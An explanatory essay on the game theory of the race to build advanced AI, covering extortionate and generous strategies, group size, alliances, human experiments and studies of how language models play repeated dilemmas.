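This debate depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The essay argues that people with power over AI already take the danger seriously enough. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, which would meet the threshold for anyone who thinks doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. If doom is only twice as bad as winning is good, 10% would fall well short.

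A commenter on the essay doubted that winning is worth so little. Someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing could see a quick victory as the difference between dying and living for a very long time. The author replied that most government officials don't think this way, although the heads of AI labs might. If lab heads do, companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in a stag hunt.

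Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's evidence is selective. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

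Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games, so the labs' racing does not show which game they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace distinguishes what people do from what it would benefit them to do. She imagines cities racing to bring wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the race is no evidence that bringing one in is wise.

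A lab's public support for a slowdown doesn't show which game it is playing either. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down, because it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin writes that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. If a lab were sure that its rivals were holding back and that nobody would catch it racing, it would still hold back in a stag hunt but would race in a prisoner's dilemma. No lab has yet faced that choice in public.

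The payoffs in a single quarter may look worse for restraint than either model allows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses round-by-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, a deadlock in which both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. The danger builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each before accounting for the chance of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Both earn more by being safe only if that chance is above 13%. A company that judges its pace by quarterly revenue could be in this position, where speed is better in each quarter but worse over the whole race. Extortion theory does not apply to such rounds on their own, because it requires R to be above P.

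### One decisive round

A further objection is that there may be no repeated game at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive in war. Any treaty would then be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could get too far ahead for the others to respond. He contrasts this with arms control in the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. He thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as one that eliminated both arsenals, under which a few hidden bombs would have mattered enormously.

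Ash argues that a country that holds back from building superintelligence could not retaliate against a rival that built it, because building it and using it are the same act. A country with nuclear weapons, by contrast, can leave them unused and still fire back if attacked. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that in a strict winner-takes-all contest, states would race even if catastrophe was likely, because they would regard certain defeat as worse.

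If these arguments are right, there is no next round in which to punish racing, so extortion, tit-for-tat and generosity cannot work. But restraint in a stag hunt doesn't rely on punishment, so a single decisive round does not rule it out. Defeat is certain in the Lowy Institute's argument only if the rival races. The argument explains why frightened states might get stuck in mutual racing, but not why they would race against a rival they knew was holding back. Below the threshold, however, only an enforceable agreement can sustain restraint in a single round.

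The reply is that the race involves many decisions, even if one of them turns out to be final. Labs start training runs, release models and sign deals with governments and customers every few months, and each can see some of what the others did last time. Aschenbrenner's own plan also has several steps. The United States would build a lead of perhaps two years, use part of it to work on safety, and offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. China would get security from interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, while the United States kept its advantage. Unlike an extortionate strategy, this is a one-time offer, but both rely on the weaker side accepting less than an equal share because refusing would be worse.

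Abraham and colleagues take both views into account. AGI ends their game for good, but in the rounds before it, countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, these returns can make restraint harder. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of AGI in each round, suppose accelerating alone earns a country 0.2 more per round than mutual restraint. The danger c then has to exceed 3.8, instead of 2, to make restraint stable. Countries that can respond to each other can sustain restraint even below the threshold, provided that mutual restraint earns more than mutual racing before AGI arrives and the race is likely to last long enough.

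Conditional pauses would use these rounds. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading lab stop its capability research and resume if the others do not follow. During the pause, its staff would work on alignment and products. Irving admits that a company may be no more willing to accept this than an unconditional pause, because it would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, and companies seldom make such promises. An extortionate rule would require a company to judge such evidence in every round.

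## How many rivals there are and how fast each adapts

If the AI race is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the number of rivals affects which strategies last, because no lab plays against itself. This hardly matters in a population of a thousand, where an extortioner meets many other extortioners and earns nothing from them. But if there are only three labs and two of them extort, each extortioner plays half its matches against the third lab, which it beats. The smaller the group, the more beating others matters relative to doing well against one's own kind.

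### The threshold of 1 + χ

Hilbe and colleagues, in their 2013 paper on the evolution of extortion, worked out how large a group must be for win-stay, lose-shift to always earn more than extortion. The hardest case for win-stay, lose-shift is a group in which one lab uses it and the rest extort. If every pair of the M labs plays its own repeated game, the lone lab earns some surplus x over the mutual-racing payoff from each extortioner, so its average surplus is x. Each extortioner earns a surplus of χx from the lone lab and none from its other M − 2 matches, so its average surplus is χx/(M − 1). The lone lab earns more if M is greater than 1 + χ. In the donation game, having more labs play win-stay, lose-shift only widens the gap, because they do well against each other.

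With b = 3, c = 1 and a factor of 3, x is 0.31, and the averages are:

| Labs in the group | The one lab on win-stay, lose-shift | Each extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| **3** | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| **4** | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| **5** | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| **10** | 0.31 | 0.10 |

It takes a larger group to defeat greedier extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues give an example with an extortion factor of 100. In a group of five where two players use win-stay, lose-shift and three extort, the extortioners lead by 0.57 to 0.51. In an infinite population with the same mix, they would trail by 0.45 to 0.81.

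Two states can never meet the condition, because 2 is greater than 1 + χ only if χ is below 1, which is not extortion. Five labs meet it when χ is 3, but not when χ is 4 or more.

The threshold shows which strategy scores higher, but the effect on restraint depends on how the lower scorer responds. A state facing an extortionate rival ends up restrained if it adapts to raise its own score, but if it copies the rival's strategy, both end up racing. So extortion can be the more successful strategy in a group of two and still destroy restraint.

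Applying the threshold to labs also means assuming that each lab can treat each rival differently, can see what rivals earn and what rule they follow, and copies whoever earns more.

### From two players to a hundred

The threshold comes from comparing two strategies. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations of 2 to 100 in which a newcomer could use any memory-one strategy. Everyone in the population starts with the same strategy. Each newcomer's strategy consists of four randomly drawn probabilities, and it either dies out or takes over before the next newcomer arrives. After ten million newcomers, the researchers compared the time the population had spent near extortionate strategies with the time expected by chance.

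Extortion did better than chance only in small populations. Its advantage disappeared above about ten players in the donation game and above about twenty with the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. Average payoffs rose with population size. Above twenty players in the donation game, the population spent more than 98% of its time near win-stay, lose-shift, although only about 2% of memory-one rules are that close to it.

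Hilbe and colleagues tested the explanation by letting players meet themselves. Extortion then lost its advantage even in small populations, and rules like win-stay, lose-shift did well at every population size. The results also held when they varied the benefit of cooperation, the strength of selection and the way strategies spread.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and extortion does better than chance in groups of that size, even though five labs meet the threshold when the factor is 3. One likely reason is that the simulations include rules of every factor, and in a group of five, any rule with a factor of 4 or more survives a lone newcomer. Doing better than chance doesn't mean that extortion is common, and the small populations where it does best have the lowest average payoffs.

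In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe and colleagues studied every rule that sets a linear relation between the two players' scores, and let populations change by small steps. Populations of two always drift towards the lowest payoff. In a larger population of size M, players become steadily more generous until everyone restrains if the factor χ is below M − 1, but payoffs fall if χ is above it. This is the same 1 + χ threshold as before, and it also limits generosity. In a group of five, a generous rule with a factor above 4 lets a lone newcomer gain by racing. Stewart and Plotkin's stricter limit on forgiveness also protects against a newcomer whose strategy spreads by luck.

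To test whether populations need extortion to escape from racing, Hilbe and colleagues also ran the model with all rules close to extortion barred. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. Populations that did reach cooperation did not keep it forever. Generous players and players who always restrain earn the same from each other, so unconditional restraint can spread by chance. Once enough players have stopped punishing anyone, racing becomes advantageous again. A group of labs that had held back for years might similarly let its means of retaliation lapse, since it would see no harm until somebody raced.

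### When the slower side wins

In a single population, an extortioner's success creates more extortioners for her to meet. This cannot happen if the two sides belong to separate populations. Hilbe and colleagues give the examples of buyers and sellers, and of rulers and subjects. A seller who extorts buyers never plays against another seller.

Extortion can still be short-lived, because an extortioner whose opponents always show restraint is tempted to race all the time, and its racing makes them stop showing restraint. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion lasts only if the extortioner changes its strategy much more slowly than its opponents do.

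Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with its own group of 20 symbionts, smaller organisms that live inside it. All of them began by cooperating unconditionally. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same speed, both ended up always defecting. When symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they gained at first by defecting against hosts that had not yet changed. Over time, however, the hosts that did best were those that rewarded cooperation while keeping most of the gains, and the symbionts adapted to them by cooperating. In the plotted run, the hosts ended up with more than ten times the symbionts' gain.

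Biologists call this the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The fast side is like Press and Dyson's adapting rival, and the slow side is like the extortioner, whose strategy is fixed. Being slow commits a side to its strategy, which labs and governments otherwise find hard to do.

Legislatures and AI labs seem at first to fit these conditions. They are separate populations, since a parliament doesn't copy the strategies of the companies it regulates, and they change at very different speeds. If a lab revised its approach every month, a legislature that changed its laws once in seventeen years would be about 200 times slower. The plotted runs cover only equal speeds and a 200-fold difference, so they do not show how large the difference has to be.

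However, the hosts in the simulation are slow only to change their rules. They apply those rules in every round, as quickly as the symbionts act. A legislature that takes three years to respond to a dangerous release is slow both to change its rules and to apply them, and a lab could gain a great deal before the response came. A law that automatically tightened or loosened limits after each release would be closer to the hosts' behavior, because it would be hard to amend but quick to apply.

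Legislatures also have no obvious reason to adopt extortion. The hosts evolved it over 2,000 generations, as the offspring of successful hosts replaced unsuccessful ones. Voters replace governments, but seldom for failing to gain enough from AI labs' restraint. A regulator may not want a larger share, and could use the advantage of adapting slowly just to make restraint worthwhile for labs.

The effect does not help a slow lab facing a fast one if the two copy each other's strategies, because the labs then belong to one population.

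### Many labs in one game

All these results come from two-player games, but a lab has only one pace of development, which affects all its rivals at once. If Lab A races to punish Lab B, it also harms labs C, D and E, even if they have held back. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* makes this point about many-player games in general, where the only way to punish one defector is to stop cooperating with everybody.

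Game theorists often model situations with several rivals as a public goods game. Each of n players decides whether to contribute c to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r, a number between 1 and n, and shared equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. For AI labs, contributing would mean holding back, and the shared benefit would be safety. With five labs, c = 1 and r = 3, each lab earns 2 if all hold back and 0 if none does. A lab that holds back recovers only 0.6 of its contribution of 1, so it would gain 0.4 by racing instead.

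Extortionate rules exist in this game too. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, showed that one player can tie her score to the average score of all the others, whatever they do. But above a certain group size there is a limit to how much she can demand:

χ_max = (n − 1)r / [(n − 1)r − n]

This is the ratio a lab would get if it always raced while every other lab held back. In the example with five labs, it would earn 2.4 and the others 1.4 each, a ratio of 1.71. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a player who holds back against a constant racer does worse than if both raced. In the larger group, the labs that hold back still gain from each other's restraint, which the racing lab cannot prevent.

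| Labs in the game | Largest factor if r = 1.5 | If r = 2 | If r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 9 | 3 | 1.8 |
| **5** | 6 | 2.67 | 1.71 |
| **10** | 3.86 | 2.25 | 1.59 |
| **Very many** | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) reached the same limit in a different way. They noted that a large extortion factor is possible in a large group only when r is close to 1, which leaves little to extort. They suggested that more participants and a greater benefit from cooperation both protect a group against extortion.

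For someone who hopes to force restraint, though, the more serious problem is that the extortioner controls only the others' average payoff. Suppose one of five labs extorts with a factor of 1.25, and r is 3. If the other four always hold back, the extortioner holds back in 57% of rounds and earns 2.17, while they earn 1.74 each. If one of the four switches to constant racing, the extortioner holds back in only 42% of rounds. The racer's payoff still rises to 2.05, while the three labs that continue to hold back fall to 1.05 each. The four would do best as a group by all holding back, but each does better by racing. This conflict cannot arise with only two labs, because the extortioner has a single rival.

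### Two kinds of group size

In the pairwise simulations, having more players helped cooperation. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, found the opposite when they increased the number of players in a single game. Players drawn at random from a larger population played a repeated public goods game in groups, and could copy those who earned more. They could choose from five strategies, including a generous rule and an extortionate one, each with a factor of 1.25. The generous rule was the most common in groups of fewer than six. In groups of eight, the population ended up either always racing or extorting.

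The change follows from their formula. A lone constant racer earns more than generous players if the group is larger than (2χ − 1)/(χ − 1), which is 6 when the factor χ is 1.25. In a group of ten, a generous rule would need a factor below 1.125 to keep racers out, so it would have to be almost as strict as plain reciprocity. Average payoffs also fell as groups grew when players could use any memory-one strategy.

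The effect of adding AI developers depends on how they interact. If labs or states play each other separately and learn from each other's results, adding more of them makes it harder for unfair strategies to survive. If the labs' restraint goes into one common pool of safety, adding more gives each lab less influence on the rest and more reason to race. The second case seems closer to the race between companies, because a company sets one pace for all its competitors.

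Hilbe and colleagues also tested a player who kept a fixed strategy while her partners adjusted theirs over time. As the group grew, she became less able to draw them into cooperation, whichever strategy she used. They concluded that repetition alone is not enough for cooperation in large groups, and suggested that rewards or penalties between pairs of members, alliances, and central institutions that enforce cooperation could help.

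### What an alliance changes

In the 2014 paper, an alliance is a set of players who agree to use the same rule. Hilbe and colleagues showed that allies together can enforce more extreme terms on outsiders than any of them could alone. With five labs and r = 3, a single lab can enforce an extortion factor of at most 1.71, two allies 2.25 and three allies 6. Four allies can set it as high as they like. The limit disappears once the allies make up at least (r − 1)/r of the group, which is two thirds when r = 3.

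An alliance of four also makes the game work like the two-player one again, because the one outsider now bears the whole effect of its own choices. If the four allies together enforce a factor of 3, each ally's own rule has a factor of only 1.2 against the average of the other four labs. The fifth lab then earns 0.34 by always holding back and 0 by always racing, so it holds back.

But the allies do badly too. Each holds back in only 31% of rounds and earns 1.03, although every lab would earn 2 if all held back. The allies punish each other because the rule makes each one race in response to the other allies' lapses as well as the outsider's. Under a fair rule, the many-player version of tit-for-tat, each would instead hold back with a probability equal to the share of other labs that held back in the previous round. If they all used this rule and everyone began by holding back, they would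 all keep doing so.

Simulations in the 2014 paper support this. Alliances of different sizes played in groups of seven with r = 3, against outsiders who used random memory-one rules. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over outsiders, and fair ones kept payoffs within the group most equal. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the most by being generous, because they avoided long feuds after a single lapse.

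Generosity can also attract the last outsider. If all the other labs use a rule that is generous but not too generous, the outsider does best by using it too. With five labs, the generosity factor must be below 1.33. A lab outside an extortionate alliance has no reason to adopt the alliance's rule. The allies must still agree on the rule and keep to it, and Hilbe and colleagues left how alliances form to later work.

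Alliances have less power in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player's contribution gives everyone the full benefit b and the volunteer pays c. However many allies join, the largest extortion factor is b/(b − c), which is 1.5 if b is 3 and c is 1. A safety technique that any one lab could develop and publish for all might create such a game. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* shows that extortion also exists where groups must reach a joint target.

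More players also make it harder to set up Press's "enforceable treaty", in which each side controls the other's score. In a public goods game, a single player can fix the others' average score only if the group has no more than 2r/(r − 1) members. With r = 3, the limit is three labs. In a group of five, at least three labs would have to act together to fix the average score of the other two, and four would have to act together to set the fifth lab's score anywhere between 0 and 2.

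### Firms that choose how much to produce

The public goods game still gives each lab only two moves. In a Cournot oligopoly, which economists have long studied, several firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The price falls as their total output rises. They would all earn more if they all restricted output, but each is tempted to produce extra. Restricting output is bad for customers, but the firms face the same problem as labs trying to show restraint.

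*Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* proves that a firm in this market cannot extort at all with a rule that switches between two levels of production. Part of the reason is that rivals can all flood the market, so that each of them loses as much as a firm can lose. An extortioner with a factor of 2 and a baseline of zero would then have to lose twice as much to keep to her ratio, which is impossible. In the prisoner's dilemma, rivals have no move worse than ordinary racing. If a lab could race recklessly enough to harm everyone far more than usual, an extortionate rule might fail in the same way. The proof doesn't cover rules that use more than two levels of production, though its authors expect the result to hold for them too.

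The fair rule, which keeps a firm's long-run profit equal to its rivals' average, exists in this market. A firm that uses it normally produces its share of what a fully competitive market would supply, and sometimes floods the market to make profits equal again. The study simulated this rule against rivals that learned by making tiny changes to their strategies and keeping those that raised their profit. The rivals could choose between the restricted output that suits all firms and the higher output that each would choose in a single round.

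The fair rule worked against one learning rival but failed against two. The single rival came to restrict its output in every round, and its average profit approached the 0.054 that this earns. The two rivals' profits settled at about 0.040 each, although each would have earned 0.050 if both had always restricted output. Each gained by producing more whenever the fair firm was producing normally, whatever effect this had on the fair firm later. They restricted output together only when the fair firm flooded the market, and produced more again once it stopped.

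## Whether people give in to unfair terms

The learning rivals in these simulations keep any change that raises their own score. But a person who notices that the other side always takes the larger share may prefer to earn less than give in. Researchers can test this by programming a computer with an extortionate rule and paying people to play against it.

### Sixty students and four programs

In the experiment Hilbe and colleagues published in 2014, sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds on a computer, behind partitions. They did not know how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a person. Mutual cooperation paid 30 cents a round, mutual defection 10, and defecting against a cooperator 50, so ten cents equal one point in the usual payoffs.

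Each student faced one program throughout. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and opened by defecting. The other two were generous, with the same factors, and opened by cooperating. Against all four, a student would have earned the most in the long run by cooperating in every round.

| Program | Its average if the student always cooperated | Its actual average |
|---|---|---|
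| **Extortionate, factor 3** | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| **Extortionate, factor 1.5** | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| **Generous, factor 1.5** | 3 | 2.35 |
| **Generous, factor 3** | 3 | 2.37 |

The extortionate programs outscored their partners, as the theory guarantees. With an extortion factor of 3, the program averaged 1.92 and the students about 1.3. But the generous programs, which let their partners score higher, earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

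The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. From the first ten rounds to the last ten, cooperation rose from 53% to 76% with the generous programs but only from 30% to 40% with the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the thirty facing generous programs.

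### What refusal costs each side

Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner costs money, so Hilbe and colleagues treat it as a form of punishment. Against the harsher extortionate program, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. This ratio of about 2.6 is similar to those typically used in experiments where people pay to fine each other. A student who defected in all sixty rounds earned about €5.40 less than one who always cooperated.

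Milinski, one of the experimenters, said in the Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful* that an extorted player is "forced to cooperate more and more" to increase his profit. Many of the students evidently did not feel forced, and more than half of all participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

The students may not have meant to punish anyone, though. Over the whole experiment, they cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. A player who only followed those two percentages would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, close to the actual 34% and 68%. This is not an independent test, because the percentages come from the same students. But it suggests that ordinary reciprocity accounts for most of the gap, because the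 extortionate programs defect more often and people defect in return.

Labs would find extortion easier to resist if they didn't have to recognise it first, and a lab that speeds up after its rival has raced doesn't have to. To punish extortion deliberately, Lab B would have to recognise it, and the exact test requires all four of Lab A's probabilities. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to detect extortion from observed play, but a few quarters of behaviour would provide little data for it.

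### More time, and a partner known to be a machine

Sixty rounds may be too few for people to learn what a partly random opponent will reward. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a larger version with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). They used the two programs with a factor of 3. Half of the students played at least 60 rounds and half at least 500. The researchers told half of each group that they were playing a fixed computer program, and told the rest only that they had a fixed opponent.

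| | Students knew it was a computer | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | No significant difference in the programs' scores | Generous program earned more |
| **500 rounds** | Extortionate program earned more, 2.94 against 2.26 | Generous program earned more, by a wider margin |

Extortion won only when students had both the time and the information. With both, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate program (68% of rounds) as with the generous one (65%). Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose slowly, from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Over the last 60 rounds that program averaged 3.13, more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

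Longer games did not make extortion more successful when students didn't know what they were playing against. Over 500 rounds, they cooperated with the extortionate program less and less, presumably because the extra rounds gave them more chances to notice that they were doing badly.

Disclosure seems to work by weakening retaliation. Students who knew that they faced a computer were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. However, students who thought they might be facing a person could also have held out in the hope of better terms, which makes no sense against a fixed program. The experiment cannot separate resentment from bargaining. That would require a human extortioner who had visibly bound herself to her rule, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat her like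 a computer.

If people refuse unfair terms mainly because they resent the person behind them, a lab that demanded such terms would probably face resistance even if it had committed itself to them. A believable commitment would remove the reason to refuse if people are instead holding out for a better offer.

The 2016 result is the best laboratory evidence that extortion can produce cooperation, but generosity still produced more of it. When students knew they were playing a program and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program cooperated in about 42% of rounds and the generous one in about 74%, as calculated from the published averages. Counting both players, 55% of all choices were cooperative with extortion and 69% with generosity, even though extortion earned its user more.

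The time it took is also a problem. At one decision a quarter, 500 rounds would take 125 years, and even at one a week they would take almost ten.

### Strategies that do not bend

The students who refused to cooperate hurt themselves as well as the extortioner. Lab B can hold out with less harm to itself by using what Chen and Fu call an unbending strategy, a fixed strategy against which an extortioner earns less the more she demands.

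Suppose Lab B commits to the generous rule with a factor of 2. It always restrains after Lab A has restrained. It also restrains one time in eight after Lab A has raced alone, and one time in four after both have raced. Whatever Lab A does, Lab B's score falls short of 3 by twice as much as Lab A's does. Lab A, meanwhile, uses an extortionate rule, which keeps its gain above 1 at χ times Lab B's. Both conditions hold only if Lab A's average is

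s_A = (4χ − 1) / (2χ − 1).

This falls as χ rises:

| Extortion factor χ | Lab A against a lab that always restrains | Lab A against the generous rule | Lab B with the generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **1.5** | 3.31 | 2.5 | 2 |
| **2** | 3.5 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| **3** | 3.73 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| **5** | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

Lab A still outscores Lab B at every extortion factor above 1, but it scores highest when it demands nothing extra. A lab that wants to beat its rival may therefore keep extorting, while a lab that wants a high score will lower its demands until the split is fair.

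Chen and Fu prove that every zero-determinant strategy with a factor above 1 and a baseline above the mutual-racing payoff has this property. The rule (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which a computer search had found earlier, has it too. Tit-for-tat is the limiting case, since it holds an extortioner to a payoff of 1 a round whatever she demands. Win-stay, lose-shift does give in under the usual payoffs. An extortioner earns more from it by demanding more, getting 2.25 a round with a factor of 2 and 2.36 with a factor of 3. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore a poor defence for a single lab against a single extortioner, even though it helps a population escape from racing.

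Lab B also loses less by resisting with the generous rule than by racing until the terms improve. If Lab A insists on a factor of 2, Lab B gets 2.25 a round by accepting, 1.67 by playing the generous rule and 1 by racing throughout. Compared with accepting, Lab B therefore loses 0.58 a round under the generous rule and 1.25 by racing. Lab A loses 1.17 a round when Lab B plays the generous rule.

### Which side commits first

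Press and Dyson fix the extortioner's strategy and let her rival adapt, so the rival gives in. Chen and Fu reverse the roles, so the extortioner gives in. Both results favour the side whose strategy is fixed.

If neither lab gives way, Lab A's factor of 2 against Lab B's generous rule gives Lab A 2.33 a round and Lab B 1.67. Lab A could then gain 0.67 a round by offering equal terms, and Lab B could gain 0.58 by accepting unequal ones. Neither has much more reason to yield than the other, so the outcome probably depends on which lab can persuade the other that it will not change.

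Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds. In their model, unbending players who learn quickly can still bring about fairness, as long as they remain somewhat unbending. But these players start out with an unbending strategy, while a lab that starts with ordinary quarterly adjustments may give in before it finds one. Chen and Fu add that extortion is hard to recognise in real time, and that people in experiments gave up resisting when the extortioner had more power or earned a bonus for winning.

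People can also extort others if their partners can see what they are doing. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports on a related game in which only one of the two players had any reason to exploit the other. When partners could see how often that player had cooperated so far, 34% of the players in that role earned more than mutual cooperation pays, and 59% did when they had to submit their strategy in advance. None did when partners could see only the last move. A visible record works like a commitment, because a player who cooperates less than usual loses the reputation that keeps her partners cooperating.

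An unbending lab would need a similar record. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, which resembles tit-for-tat, has existed only since February 2026.

### Why purely selfish learning does badly

Two labs that both adapt their strategies may never reach cooperation. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* simulates pairs of selfish learners. After each repeated game, a learner tries a slightly different strategy and keeps it if it raises the learner's own score. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. Pairs that began by always defecting kept defecting, because no small change by one player made cooperation worthwhile for either.

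The same simulations include a learner who cares about fairness. She tends to keep changes to her strategy that raise the players' total score when their scores are close, and changes that narrow the gap when their scores are far apart. If both players start by always defecting, their scores are equal but low, so she begins to cooperate now and then. This lowers her score and opens a gap, which she closes by making her cooperation depend on her partner's. Her selfish partner then gains by cooperating too. Most pairs with one such learner end up cooperating, even when the benefit of cooperation is small.

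The learner needs to aim for both a higher total and equal scores. A learner who wanted only a higher total ended up cooperating unconditionally while the selfish partner defected, and one who wanted only equality got equal but low scores.

This is why selfish learning is unstable. If players copy whichever way of learning has earned more, a few fairness-minded learners can take over a selfish population, as long as players wait for about 60 adjustments or more before comparing earnings. If they compare after fewer than about 20, selfish learners win. A lab that revised its strategy every quarter would make 20 adjustments in five years and 60 in fifteen. Companies under pressure to show results may compare too early to ever see the advantage of fairness.

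The same paper reanalyses the 2014 experiment, comparing the two programs with a factor of 3. Students cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds against both. By the last three rounds they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortionate one. Selfish learners would have come to cooperate with both, but simulated learners who cared about fairness held back from the extortionate one, as the students did. The paper's claim that the difference disappears once people know they face a computer holds only for Wang and colleagues' 500-round games. In the 60-round games, students who knew still cooperated significantly less with the extortionate program.

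A concern for fairness helps most when the partner can change their behavior. Against an extortioner who never changes, a learner who cares about fairness earns less than one who gives in.

### From students to boards and governments

Companies should be readier than students in a laboratory to accept unfair terms. The students risk a few euros and answer to nobody, but a board that refused terms better than a race out of pride would have to explain the loss to its investors. Governments may be less ready to accept, since voters can reward a leader for refusing to be pushed around, even if the country ends up worse off. These are guesses, because neither experiment studied organisations.

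*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which groups elected representatives to decide how much to contribute to a joint target. Voters favoured representatives who got the other groups to make up what their own group held back. If two AI labs or two governments chose their negotiators in the same way, both might send extortioners, and the two sides would then end up racing.

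Wang and colleagues argue that organisations can look like machines to those who deal with them, as when a dominant firm keeps a rigid policy towards a smaller one or a state institution faces private companies. A lab might well treat an export regulation as fixed, as the students treated the disclosed program, and look for the best response. Two rival labs are less likely to see each other that way, because their chief executives are well-known people who criticise each other in public and can change course within days. Lab B would see Lab A's unfair terms as a choice that somebody had made and could reverse.

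Answering in kind seems more likely than resentment to carry over from students to organisations, because it requires no strong feelings or calculation. A board that sees a competitor launch a risky model can approve its own launch the same week. Against an extortioner, matching the launch has the same effect as deliberately refusing unfair terms.

### How language models play these games

Companies and governments increasingly use AI systems to prepare decisions, and these systems may one day recommend whether a lab should restrain itself or race. Several research groups tested language models in repeated dilemmas in 2025 and 2026.

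In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The models played similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever its partner did. Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, cooperating 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected.

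Affonso names no extortioner among the fixed opponents, which include tit-for-tat and always defect, but the two percentages for Opus 4.6 allow a rough calculation. Against the 2014 programs with a factor of 3, a player that followed those percentages exactly would cooperate in about 76% of rounds with the generous program and 9% with the extortionate one. It would earn 1.10 a round from the extortioner, compared with 1.91 if it always cooperated, and so would resist extortion even more firmly than the students did. The calculation assumes that the model would behave the same way in a long game as in a ten-round one and would not work out what the opponent rewards.

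A new version can change how a model plays. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had found nearly the opposite in tournaments with older models, where Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile surroundings and did very badly there. A lab that relied on a model's advice could therefore switch from tit-for-tat to constant racing because of a software update, without anyone deciding to. Its rivals could not tell whether the change was deliberate.

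The models Affonso tested knew that the game would end after ten rounds. In the tenth round, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated in more than half of the games up to the ninth. A rival would have had little chance of telling the two apart before the last round.

Models can also misidentify their opponents. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a small open model with 14 billion parameters. They interrupted its written reasoning after each sentence and prompted it to identify the kind of opponent it was facing. Against tit-for-tat, its final answer was wrong in almost half of the rounds. As mutual defections increased, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, and it defected in return. In nearly 95% of the rounds that ended with a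 wrong answer, it had given the right one earlier. Its confidence also rose as the game went on, whether or not its answer was right.

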